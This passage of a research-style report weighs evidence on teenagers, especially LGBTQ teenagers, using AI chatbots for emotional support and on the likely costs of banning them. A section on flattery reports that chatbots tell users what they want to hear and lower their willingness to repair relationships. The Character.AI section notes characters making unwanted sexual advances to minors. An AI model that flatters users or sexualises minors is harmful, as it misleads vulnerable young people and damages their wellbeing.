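People who argue that LGBTQ teenagers rely on chatbots more than their peers are likely to quote a figure from The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. On 18 November 2026, it reported that 40% of the participants in one of its studies had at some point used an AI chatbot for mental health support, about twice the 19.2% that RAND found among Americans aged 12 to 21.

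Project SPARK has no straight, cisgender participants, so any comparison has to use another survey for that group, and the answer depends on which survey is used. Project SPARK's figure looks high next to RAND's result but low next to the 49.5% that Myers and colleagues found for socioemotional support. The RAND study can't provide a proper comparison on its own, because McBain and colleagues did not compare respondents by sexual orientation or gender identity.

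Two surveys show how much the wording of a question can matter. Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that figure for 13-to-17-year-olds in England and Wales. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of students in England, most of them aged 11 to 18, had used AI for such support in the past year. Its questionnaire asked where students had gone for mental health support and listed AI among the options, next to websites and specialist services. Many other surveys ask what people use AI for. A pupil who once complained to ChatGPT about a friend might report mental health support as one of those uses, but not list AI as a place they had gone for it. The two surveys differed in other ways too, but those differences seem unlikely to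 explain a ninefold gap on their own. The twofold gap between The Trevor Project's and RAND's figures is therefore weak evidence about the effect of being LGBTQ.

The 40% also covers people aged 13 to 24, and adults probably raise it, as they do in RAND's survey. SPARK began collecting data in September 2023, so anyone who joined then at 16 was an adult by the end of 2025. The figure also counts any use, even once. In RAND's survey, 42.8% of users sought advice at least monthly. If the same were true in SPARK, about 17% of its participants would do so.

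SPARK's 1,689 participants are also not typical of LGBTQ youth. The Trevor Project describes 53% of them as transgender, nonbinary or questioning their gender, and 68% as young people of colour. In The Trevor Project's *Project SPARK Interim Report*, 80% of those who had wanted mental health care said at the start of the study that they had been able to get it, compared with 56% in the organisation's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026). RAND found that young people who talk to a doctor about their mental health are more likely to ask a chatbot as well, so this sample may overstate chatbot use.

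The November brief also reports that 76% of the national survey's LGBTQ+ respondents had ever used AI tools. Surgo's figure for young people in general was 78%, so LGBTQ youth seem about as likely as their peers to have tried AI. The 76% is compatible with Rithm's 34%, even though at most 24% of The Trevor Project's respondents had never used AI, because a 17-year-old who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave it up in 2025 would count toward both figures. Liem's account suggests that many people have tried AI and then given it up.

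Another 40% figure comes from a different survey. Hopelab (2025) studied LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 22, and according to PR Newswire's *New research reveals positive associations between online content creators and community connection*, 40% of respondents had ongoing conversations with chatbots and another 16% were open to it. Those conversations may be about anything, so this isn't a second measurement of support-seeking. The press release puts the figure under "high chatbot use among transgender and nonbinary youth", so it's unclear whether the 40% describes them or everyone in the survey.

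### Transgender teenagers

The survey by Okechukwu and colleagues is the best evidence that some LGBTQ teenagers use chatbots more than their peers. The researchers asked 24,132 students in the same schools the same question. Nearly all were minors, and about 650 described themselves as transgender or gender diverse. The odds that these 650 had used AI for mental health support were 2.24 times those of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 3.09).

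That estimate adjusts for depression and anxiety, self-harm, loneliness, bullying and several other things, so it compares transgender students with others who are about equally distressed and lonely. Since transgender teenagers tend to be more distressed than their classmates, the unadjusted gap is probably wider. The absolute numbers are still small. If a student has the average 2.7% chance of having turned to AI for support in the past year, odds 2.24 times as high would raise that chance to about 5.9%. On this measure, more than nine in ten transgender students had not turned to AI for support.

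The schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the students answered between February and May 2025, before much of the resistance that Liem describes. The analysis also did not separate students by sexual orientation, so the comparison group included gay, lesbian and bisexual students who aren't transgender, and the result can't be extended to them.

### How the findings could all be true

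The most likely explanation for the conflicting findings is that "LGBTQ" covers groups that behave differently. The evidence of high use comes from transgender students or samples with many transgender participants, while the evidence of low use comes from general surveys, in which most LGBTQ+ respondents are probably cisgender and bisexual, gay or lesbian. The findings from Rithm, The Trevor Project and the English survey could all be correct if transgender teenagers seek support from chatbots more often than their peers and other LGBTQ teenagers do so less often. Researchers could test this by asking everyone the same question and reporting results for transgender teenagers separately from those for other LGBTQ teenagers.

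LGBTQ teenagers may also mostly avoid chatbots, with a minority using them heavily. Their tendency to hide their use makes this more plausible, since someone who hides it from friends may also hide it from a survey. Rithm's low rates of dependence are evidence against a large minority of heavy users, but the arithmetic above allows for a small one.

Even if LGBTQ teenagers use chatbots less, a ban could still do more harm to those who do use them. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 LGBTQ teenagers get useful support from a chatbot, as do 15 of 100 other teenagers. Six of the 10 have nobody else to turn to, compared with three of the 15. If a ban does one point of harm to a user with other support and four points to a user without it, the average harm is 2.8 points per LGBTQ user and 1.6 points per other user.

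| | LGBTQ teenagers | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Users per 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Users with nobody else | 6 | 3 |
| Total loss | 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 28 | 12 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 24 |
| Loss per user | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The LGBTQ group has a third fewer users, yet it loses more both per user and in total. The result for the total is less certain. If the group had eight users in the same mix, the loss per user would still be 2.8 points, but the group's total loss would fall to 22.4, below the other group's 24.

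These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Rithm found that LGBTQ+ respondents more often feel they have no one to turn to, which makes it plausible that each LGBTQ+ user would lose more from a ban. But that finding covers all LGBTQ+ respondents, including those who don't use chatbots, and the non-users may be lonelier than the users.

### Why some LGBTQ teenagers use chatbots anyway

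Liem's interviews give some idea of what users would lose under a ban. One participant, a bisexual Muslim boy, wanted to know how he could be both. He expected a backlash if he asked people in his community, so he tried Reddit, where the answers were harsh. ChatGPT's answers were much the same but gentler, and Liem thinks the tone helped him accept a hard reality. Without ChatGPT, he would probably go back to Reddit.

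Another participant had plenty of support. She lived in a progressive area and estimated that about a third of her school was openly queer. She had just begun her first relationship with a girl, and when she asked her friends how to be a better partner, they told her she was doing everything right. She wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT. She would lose less from a ban than the boy would, since she could presumably find a franker friend in time. She would also have trouble under a milder rule such as New York's, which forbids chatbots from offering minors personal opinions.

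Liem concludes that a teenager can have people around and still not get the kind of support they need. Participants knew the models learn mostly from writing about straight, cisgender people, and they worried about bias. But some worked around this bias by wording their questions carefully, and found that easier than working around the prejudices or loyalties of people they knew.

The participants also ran into limits. One teenager who was working out whether they were asexual or aromantic (feeling little or no romantic attraction) preferred ChatGPT to online quizzes because it asked useful questions instead of assigning a label. The teenager then took the answers to their partner and friends, who knew them and could see them change over time. Liem worries that a chatbot tends to settle on one answer, while social media shows teenagers real people who are queer in many different ways. Liem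 told Groos that every participant wished for a person they could trust rather than a better app.

These are a few teenagers from one study, and wider research adds little. Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, found only 12 studies with direct evidence from LGBTQ+ young people, five of them about virtual reality. In one of the other seven, researchers designed a partly automated text-message helper with LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 13 to 18 who had been victimised online and had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the 20 who gave a preference, 19 wanted the helper to be fully or partly automated.

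In another trial, 20 rural LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 14 to 19 used a purpose-built chatbot on Facebook and Instagram. They liked it and exchanged an average of 49 messages, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly. With 20 participants and no control group, the trial could have detected only a large effect. It shows that isolated LGBTQ teenagers will use such a tool, but not whether it helps them.

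### What other help is there?

A chatbot ban takes more from users who have few other sources of support, as is the case for many LGBTQ minors. The Trevor Project surveyed more than 16,000 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24 between March and October 2025. Of those who had wanted mental health care in the past year, 44% could not get it, and the share was 47% among those aged 13 to 17. In that younger group, 45% had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 15% had attempted it. The organisation recruited through social media advertisements, influencers and LGBTQ+ groups, so these rates may not hold for LGBTQ minors in general, particularly those who have told nobody they are LGBTQ.

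Respondents who went without care gave reasons that help to explain the appeal of a chatbot:

- 46% could not afford care.
- 39% were afraid to talk to someone else about their mental health.
- 33% did not want to have to get a parent's permission.
- 29% feared that someone would call the police or put them in hospital against their will.
- 28% felt that a professional would not understand their sexual orientation or gender identity.

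A free chatbot avoids most of these obstacles. A parental consent rule would bring back the third, and asking permission would also put some teenagers at risk of being outed.

In a March 2025 brief by The Trevor Project, 34% of rural LGBTQ+ young people called their community supportive, compared with 67% of those elsewhere. Most LGBTQ+ young people in the organization's *Online Experiences and Mental Health of LGBTQ+ Young People* agreed that they go online to connect because they have trouble finding people they can relate to in daily life.

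It isn't clear how much online support protects LGBTQ teenagers. In the 2025 survey, 77% had a supportive space online and 52% had one at home. Among those with a supportive home, 8% had attempted suicide, compared with 12% of those without one. For supportive online spaces, the rate was 10% with or without one. Online support may do less good, or the teenagers in most trouble may look hardest for it. An earlier brief from the same organisation did find lower suicide risk among those who felt safe and understood in at least one online space, but neither result is about chatbots.

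LGBTQ+ teenagers lost one alternative to chatbots while these surveys were under way. In July 2025 the federal government ended an option on 988, the national crisis line, that had connected LGBTQ+ callers under 25 to specially trained counsellors since 2022. Black (2026) writes in *Trump killed the LGBTQ+ youth suicide lifeline* that the service reached more than 1.5 million young people. Black runs The Trevor Project, which helped to provide the service, but the organisation's research brief counts nearly 1.6 million *contacts*. The number of people must be lower, since some will have called or texted more than once.

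According to The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People*, 25% of 13-to-17-year-olds who knew of the option had used it, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24. Use was also higher in rural areas. About two-thirds of users found it at least moderately helpful. Transgender and nonbinary users were less satisfied than cisgender users, even after adjustment for other characteristics, which may be one reason transgender teenagers look elsewhere for help.

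The general 988 line and The Trevor Project's own counsellors are still available, but not everyone will switch to them. In a 2019 study cited in the brief, 26% of people who had used an LGBTQ-affirming crisis service said they would not have contacted another helpline if that service had not existed, and 48% were unsure. Some teenagers who would once have used the 988 option may now use a chatbot instead, but no survey has measured how many.

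## What do teenagers get from chatbots when they seek support?

Surveys can show why young people take their troubles to a chatbot and whether they say it helped. What they would lose under a ban depends on whether it did help, which is much harder to establish. Two American surveys from autumn 2025 produced different results even on what users say. In RAND's, more than nine in ten called the advice helpful, while in Surgo's about half were neutral or negative about the support they got.

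### Why they go to a chatbot

For Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), the nonprofit and a Harvard centre spoke that spring to 30 people aged 14 to 22. Nineteen were high school students in focus groups, and the other 11 all used AI for emotional support. Their reasons for choosing a chatbot over a person fell into six groups:

- They didn't want to burden anyone. One had been confiding in a friend about trouble with a partner, until the friend went through a breakup and couldn't bear to hear about it.
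- A chatbot would not judge them or use their secrets against them. One teenage girl asked it about her body for this reason.
- It seemed to understand. A Black woman used ChatGPT to talk about racial slights that her white best friend would not have recognised.
- It was always there. One user got a calming exercise from it at four in the morning.
- It seemed neutral in a quarrel, when friends might take sides.
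- Its advice was more detailed. A boy who was nervous before a big soccer game got several ways to calm down, while his father just told him to focus.

Thirty interviews can show that a reason exists but not how common it is. Most of the people quoted were adults, so a 14-year-old may have other reasons. For three of the reasons (burden, understanding and availability), Hopelab gives accounts only from adults.

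In Surgo's second report, 65% of those who used AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in, according to *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* by MacPhee, who heads The Jed Foundation, and Sgaier, who heads Surgo. The figure covers ages 13 to 24 and is based on few people. A Surgo researcher told WCBM's *Youth and AI* that about half the sample had struggled with their mental health in the past two years. If 12% of those used AI, that makes about 80 users, and sampling error alone could move the 65% by about ten points either way, which would still leave a majority.

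Most of Hopelab's interviewees had people they could turn to, but didn't want to burden them or expected a poor response. A survey could count these teenagers as having no one to trust, so the 65% probably includes some who live with kind parents but would never confide in them.

Fear of judgment also came up in experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). The researchers asked 1,951 people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected slightly less emotional support from it than from a person, but also much less judgment. This wasn't a study of teenagers, but the finding matches what Hopelab heard from them.

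### Why the ratings differ

In RAND's November 2025 survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful, compared with 92.7% in RAND's survey earlier that year. MacPhee and Sgaier report that in Surgo's survey, half of users felt neutral or negative about the support, and one in three wished they had not used AI for it. The gap of about 40 points in positive ratings is too large to be sampling error, even though one of the samples compared had only 80 users.

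Some of the 40-point gap between the RAND and Surgo surveys comes from wording. RAND's figure combines "somewhat helpful" and "very helpful" answers, and "somewhat" is easy to agree to. One of Surgo's respondents felt "a little better" but compared the chatbot to a band-aid on a giant gash. He could honestly have told RAND that it was somewhat helpful and told Surgo that he felt neutral. Hopelab cites Surgo's data as showing that over two-thirds of these users described AI as helpful. If that is right, at least one user in six called it helpful but felt neutral or negative about the support, and the two surveys are about 25 points apart on helpfulness, not 40.

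The samples differ too. RAND's question was broad enough to include pupils who were only nervous about exams, while Surgo asked people who had struggled with their mental health and had discussed it with AI. Suppose that half of people like Surgo's respondents would be satisfied in either survey, and that all other users would be. RAND would then get its 91.7% if one in six of its users were like Surgo's. The true share is probably higher, since about half of all the young people Surgo surveyed had struggled. The difference in samples therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

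Timing may explain more of the difference in how teenagers rate chatbot support. The Jed Foundation reports that short-term relief was common among Surgo's users but did not reliably lead to a good experience over time. A chatbot that calms a teenager enough to sleep has helped, even if the problem is just as bad in the morning. The teenager will rate the conversation highly when thinking about that night, but may not when thinking about the months around it. Benefits can also shrink without disappearing, as they did in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot built for heartbreak.

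Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest another cause. People chose an AI or a human stranger as a partner, but the researchers then assigned them at random to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. People who had wanted the AI rated it clearly above the human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than others were with the human, but otherwise gave about the same ratings. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference came from what people had wanted. Many of Surgo's users turned to AI because they had no one to trust, and presumably some of them wanted a person. That could make them harder to please than RAND's users, even if they got the same answers.

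Heavier use doesn't mean higher ratings, either. In RAND's first survey, McBain and colleagues found that Black users' odds of calling the advice helpful were 0.15 times those of white users (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.65). Yet in Surgo's survey, Black youth used AI for emotional support more often than white youth did. The RAND estimate probably rests on about 13 Black users, so it may be unreliable. If it is accurate, some of the most frequent users are among the least satisfied, and counting conversations would be a bad way to estimate what they would lose under a ban.

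Surgo's other well-known figure concerns whether chatbots encourage users to seek professional help. MindSite News reports that chatbots failed to do so 41% of the time, but Surgo's lead researcher told Hepburn that 41% of users "did not report being encouraged" to seek it. MacPhee and Sgaier give the share as about one in three. Both figures are shares of users, not of conversations, and depend on what those users remember. About two-thirds of the users treated AI as an addition to care, so some of them may not have needed the suggestion. It matters most for the third who had no other care.

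### Why flattery feels helpful

Hao Yu, who led RAND's study, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* that whether the advice helps is still an empirical question, despite the ratings. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which is one reason for doubt.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The researchers then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One affirmed whatever the user had done, about as readily as commercial models do, and the other did not.

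The participants who got the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. So users can rate a conversation highly on a question like RAND's and still come away worse placed to fix the problem. The effects come from a single, low-stakes conversation, and the participants weren't chosen to represent teenagers. A 15-year-old who discusses every quarrel with a chatbot might be affected more, or might learn to discount the praise.

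A teenage girl told Hopelab that AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear", and asked why anyone used to that would talk to somebody who might disagree. MacPhee and Sgaier say that many of Surgo's users knew the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear. That doesn't always put people off, since some of them came for comforting words.

Not all validation is flattery. One young woman told Hopelab that her best friend sometimes treats her worries as a joke, and she may have needed someone to take her seriously before she could use advice. If New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors works, teenagers there may rate them lower but get better advice from them.

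### When there is nothing else to add it to

The AI users Surgo studied were more likely to have had a neutral or negative experience if AI was their only support than if they used it before, after or alongside professional help. Surgo's Hannah Kemp told WCBM that those who used AI as a replacement described short-term relief that wasn't very helpful in the long term.

There are at least three plausible explanations. Therapists may provide most of the benefit, and patients may credit some of it to the chatbot. A therapist can also correct the chatbot's bad advice or help the patient act on its good advice. And people who have only a chatbot may have had worse problems, or less help from their families, before they used it. Surgo surveyed people only once, and a third of 80 users is about 27 people, so its survey can't show which of these explanations are right.

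All three are bad for isolated teenagers, who have the least other support for a chatbot to supplement. One participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, sometimes uses AI to work out how to start a difficult conversation. That helps a teenager much less if they have nobody to talk to.

Surgo's comparison doesn't show that isolated teenagers would be better off under a ban. It compared people who had a chatbot and professional care with people who had only a chatbot. It didn't compare either group with people who had neither, the situation many isolated teenagers would be in under a ban. A chatbot may help these teenagers less than it helps a classmate with a therapist, but still be better than no support.

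### Practice, identity and play

Teenagers want more than comfort from these conversations. Some of Hopelab's participants asked for help dealing with other people, such as how to word an email to a grieving friend. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, one user had asked ChatGPT whether to text a boy. Others, like the LGBTQ teenagers in Liem's interviews, ask questions about who they are. Such help can lead a teenager towards other people, so a chatbot's value depends on what happens afterwards.

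More teenagers use chatbots for fun than for any of these purposes. Blake, Velloso and Carter, in *How do teens really use AI companions?*, cite a Pew survey in which 47% of American teenagers used chatbots for fun, about four times the share who used them for emotional support.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that play. It describes Character.AI's official Discord community before the company ended open-ended chat for minors. The researchers analysed introductions by 4,172 users, half of whom gave their age as 13 to 17, and 148 other posts by minors. Of the minors who introduced themselves, 59% had created at least one character.

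Blake and colleagues sort what these teenagers were doing into three kinds:

- *Restoration* means looking for comfort or relief. A character from a favourite cartoon might give a pep talk before a maths test.
- *Exploration* means making things up and testing limits. A 14-year-old who loved theatre invented a troupe of unhinged travelling actors, and another teenager developed a plot that ran to three books.
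- *Transformation* means working on one's own life through a character. One 14-year-old created a trio of "fake friends" who leave the user out, and another preferred family characters because of "family issues".

A cruel character may be a villain in a story or a way to practise standing up to a bully. Some teenagers sought out sad or toxic characters on purpose, to cry or vent their anger. A filter that checks only the words would treat these uses alike, and users complained that the product blocked cartoonish violence. They also complained that characters made unwanted romantic or sexual advances, even to users who were playing a child or a sibling, which is a much more serious problem than the harmless play it sometimes blocked.

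The posts came from some of Character.AI's keenest users, who knew their peers could read them. They had reasons to mention the three-book plot and leave out an AI boyfriend, and Blake and colleagues acknowledge that stigma may have kept romance and serious distress out of the posts. Several users said that role-play had improved their writing or creativity, but nobody tested whether it had.

Play and support are also hard to separate. In a post included in *What Parents Can See*, one user says they used Character.AI only because they had no friends to role-play with. A ban limited to companion chatbots would leave most support-seeking unaffected but could remove much of this role-play.

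### What would they do instead?

Under a ban, a teenager loses the value of the chatbot minus the value of whatever they would do without it. Both values have to include harms and benefits, both immediate and later. RAND's and Surgo's ratings are rough evidence of the chatbot's value, but neither survey measured the value of what teenagers would do without it.

Three hypothetical teenagers get support from a chatbot, scored on the same scale as what they would get without it. The first gets 6 points from the chatbot and would otherwise get 5 from talking to an older sister. The second gets 3 and would otherwise lie awake and get 0. The third also gets 3, but without the chatbot would eventually tell a school counsellor and get 5.

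A ban leaves the first teenager 1 point worse off, the second 3 points worse off, and the third 2 points better off. The first would give the chatbot the highest rating but loses less from a ban than the second. The second and third would give it the same rating, even though a ban hurts the second and helps the third.

Surgo's 65% figure suggests that many users are like the second teenager, since people with no one to trust have poor alternatives. Hopelab's interviews suggest that others underrate the alternatives they have. The person who stopped confiding in a heartbroken friend did so out of kindness, but Hopelab cites research finding that talking problems through with friends does more good than harm and can strengthen the friendship. The alternatives to chatbot role-play are easier to see. Several of the teenagers in Blake's study already wrote on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction,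 though stories there aren't interactive.

Using a chatbot can also make talking to people less appealing. One of Hopelab's young adults grew irritated with friends for not replying as fast as ChatGPT. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70.1% of people who had just talked to an AI would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

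A teenager who has confided in a chatbot for a year may find people a poorer substitute for it than they would have a year earlier. If so, a ban would harm that teenager more than a 12-year-old who has never used one, and a survey of current users would overstate the harm to children who haven't started using chatbots.

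## What happens to teenagers when access is cut off?

Character.AI cut off its under-18 users in November 2025, but nobody seems to have tracked what they did next. The evidence is mainly press reports from the time, Reddit posts by users who were probably teenagers, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, a much larger experiment with a different product.

### How Character.AI closed its chatbots to minors

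On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, which several families were suing, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that minors could chat for two hours a day at first, and that the company would lower this limit in the weeks before the cutoff. American teenagers had less than four weeks to adjust. The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

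Character.AI offered a format called Stories in place of chat. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* reports that the player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software generate one, and then steers the plot by choosing between branches. That could replace some of the play Blake and colleagues found on the platform, since a teenager can still invent a plot. It does much less for a teenager who wants a favourite character to calm them before a test, because Stories doesn't allow free conversation.

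Before the cut-off, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chatbots could put some minors at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports the warning and describes the case of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had fallen in love with a chatbot. He became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After his death, she came to believe he had been going through both withdrawal and grief.

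This is only one case, and the boy lost his phone as well as the chatbot. But even a very rare reaction would harm some teenagers on a service that has a large number of them. The company told KQED that it had consulted experts in teen online safety and was closing chat gradually for this reason. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether self-harm rose afterwards, so we don't know whether the warning was right.

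### What young users said about losing access

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives the fullest account of young users' reactions. It analyses 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. A language model picked out posts that 13-to-17-year-olds had probably written, from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, it was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, though nobody could check the posters' real ages. The paper paraphrases the posts to protect the people who wrote them.

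One user had managed their mental health with an app and lost access because they were a minor. Another objected that many teenagers wanted comfort, a creative outlet or help with a difficult time, and that sexual content was not the main draw. Some of these users accepted that minors need protection. They wanted sensible limits, a block on sexual material, time to adjust and something to use instead.

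The strongest reactions were to outages and software updates. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and a third kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. None of these users had faced a ban, but a ban also takes away a familiar companion without the user's consent, so some teenagers attached to a chatbot would probably react the same way.

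The posts can't show how many teenagers would be distressed by losing access. The researchers' search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and their software looked for quotations about dependence. A teenager who didn't mind losing Character.AI probably wouldn't have written a post, and the search might well have missed it if they had.

Reports of relief are harder to find. The largest group of posts (1,730) concerns guilt, stigma, schoolwork and lost control. One user kept choosing the chatbot over revision with exams close. Such a user might be glad to have the choice removed, though someone who wants to stop may still not welcome a ban. The clearest report of relief is about social media. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety (2026), reports that some educators said students appeared relieved to be off it.

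### Where the users went

A teenager cut off from Character.AI could move to another app, return with a false age, turn to people or simply stop. Nobody has counted how many did each. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about Character.AI, includes posts about moving to other platforms and about tools users had built to make that easier. The study isn't specific to minors, but minors could read the same posts.

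Some users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues worked hard to keep a companion. One copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool rather than wait for access to return. But one user who could recreate a character on another service said it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

Returning with a false age may have been easy, at least at first. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, says Character.AI asks for a date of birth but doesn't verify it. The guide is undated and describes the end of open-ended chat as still in progress, so it may predate the new age checks the company promised. Blake and colleagues also mention anecdotal signs that young people still get in. But age checks can drive away even people who would have passed them. One Reddit user left a platform after it put them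 in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified.

Supporters of a ban presumably hope that teenagers will turn to people instead, but there is no evidence on how often that happened in the Character.AI case. That case also can't show what would happen if every chatbot were banned, because a teenager who lost a character there could still open ChatGPT, which most American teenagers already used.

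### The cost of withdrawal and the cost of never having access

A ban causes a one-time loss for teenagers who are attached to a chatbot when it closes. It also has a lasting effect on every later group of children, who never get to use one. Grieving users can tell us about the loss, but very little about how the ban affects children who come later.

In a hypothetical town, a ban cuts off 40 attached users, and each loses 10 points from withdrawal, a one-time total of 400. Every year, another group of children reaches the age at which they would have started using chatbots, and 30 of them would have used one for support. If each of those 30 loses 3 points over their teenage years, the total loss is 90 points per year group. After five year groups, the lasting loss reaches 450 points, more than the loss from withdrawal.

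Now suppose that chatbots would have left each of those 30 children 1 point worse off, perhaps by replacing conversations with friends. The ban then gains 30 points per year group and makes up for the harm of withdrawal after 14 year groups. So we can't tell from how painful the withdrawal is whether the ban does good or harm in the long run.

A government could also make withdrawal easier without giving up the ban. It could require longer notice, a usage limit that falls over months instead of weeks, or help for users who are struggling to leave. It could also let existing users keep access until they turn 18 and bar only new ones. Someone who was 13 in November 2025 will be 18 by November 2030, so the exemption would expire on its own within five years. But this exemption would leave the most attached teenagers using a product that the government considers too dangerous for anyone else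 their age.

### Australia's ban on social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By early March 2026, the platforms had blocked more than 310,000 accounts in addition to those they had already removed, according to eSafety's update.

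Survey results are less impressive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the ban and about three months after it began.

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
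| Parent unaware, among children who used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the ban still had one afterwards, and roughly a quarter had none. Most of that quarter kept using the platforms without an account of their own. Only about 6% of the original account holders had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Shepparton News reported that an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents also found that about seven in ten children had kept accounts on the main platforms, though only about half had kept one on YouTube.

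Most children who kept accounts didn't need a sophisticated workaround. Half of them said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7.4% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. About one in nine had help from a parent.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for 408 adolescents, most of them recruited through parents. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. The study also compared participants just under 16 with those just over it, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger ones. It estimated that the law lowered the share using social media daily by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of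 83. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in this comparison, too few to show whether the law reduced or increased daily use.

In a simpler comparison from the same study, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14-to-15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Although the samples are small and the ages differ, this hints at an effect, so it would be wrong to conclude that the ban did nothing.

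Neither study suggests that children replaced social media with chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of each age group thought they were spending less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8% to 12% thought they were spending more. Both studies are weak tests of displacement, though, because so few children had lost anything they needed to replace.

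Children also expected the ban to be worse than it was. Beforehand, 43.8% predicted a negative effect on themselves and 19.3% a positive one. Three months later, 19.9% reported a negative effect, 11.5% a positive one, and 65.4% none. Wellbeing, sleep and psychological distress had not measurably changed. Much of this must be because most children kept their access, so Australia provides little evidence about what happens when a ban works.

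Before the ban, 13-to-15-year-olds expected a worse effect than 10-to-12-year-olds did. This fits the distinction between losing access and never having it, since most platforms had already set a minimum age of 13 and the younger children officially had no access.

### LGBTQ, disabled and remote young people

The official figures don't yet show whether the ban hit some groups harder. eSafety's sample of 803 included only 11 transgender or gender-diverse children, and the regulator plans to report on LGBTIQ+ children, children with disabilities and those in remote areas when it has larger samples. For now, the evidence comes mostly from organisations that speak for these groups and have criticised the ban.

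Minus18, an Australian charity for LGBTIQ+ youth, says the social media ban has had a mixed and inconsistent effect on its community. Its general manager said in SBS's *In the wake of the social media ban* that many young people had stayed connected through existing channels, while others had moved to unmonitored spaces, where they might not ask for help for fear of getting into trouble. Minus18 responded by opening a moderated server on Discord, a chat service, for people aged 13 to 19. It soon had more than 500 members and about twice as many on a waiting list.

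About two-thirds of those who wanted a place were still waiting for one. Some of them were over 16 and had not lost access to anything. The server opened in response to the ban, so we can't compare this demand with demand before the ban. But the waiting list shows that a good substitute can run out of room. A government that expects moderated services to replace what it bans would have to pay for enough of them.

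Children and Young People with Disability Australia (CYDA), an advocacy organisation, surveyed 118 people for *How Australia’s social media ban impacts children and young people with disability* (2026), but only 23 of them were disabled and under 16. Among those 23, 95% still used social media in some way, yet 48% (about eleven people) were struggling to stay connected with friends or support networks and 38% felt isolated or lonely. The sample is small, and people who disliked the ban were probably more likely to answer.

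Nearly all of them still had access, yet many felt cut off. Some may have been lonely already. But a ban can also remove the useful part of a service without ending access to it. Someone who watches videos without an account can't message friends, and someone who keeps an account may find that friends have lost theirs.

There are forecasts about how remote children will fare, but hardly any results. Before the ban, Minus18's chief executive said in Star Observer's *The Social Media Ban Is Here* that the internet was a source of safety and support, especially for LGBTQ+ young people in regional and rural areas and those who couldn't come out to their families. That is plausible, but 84% of the sample in the study by Barnes and colleagues lived in major cities, and the 70 participants who lived elsewhere were too few to reveal much about remote teenagers.

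### Why a chatbot ban would be different
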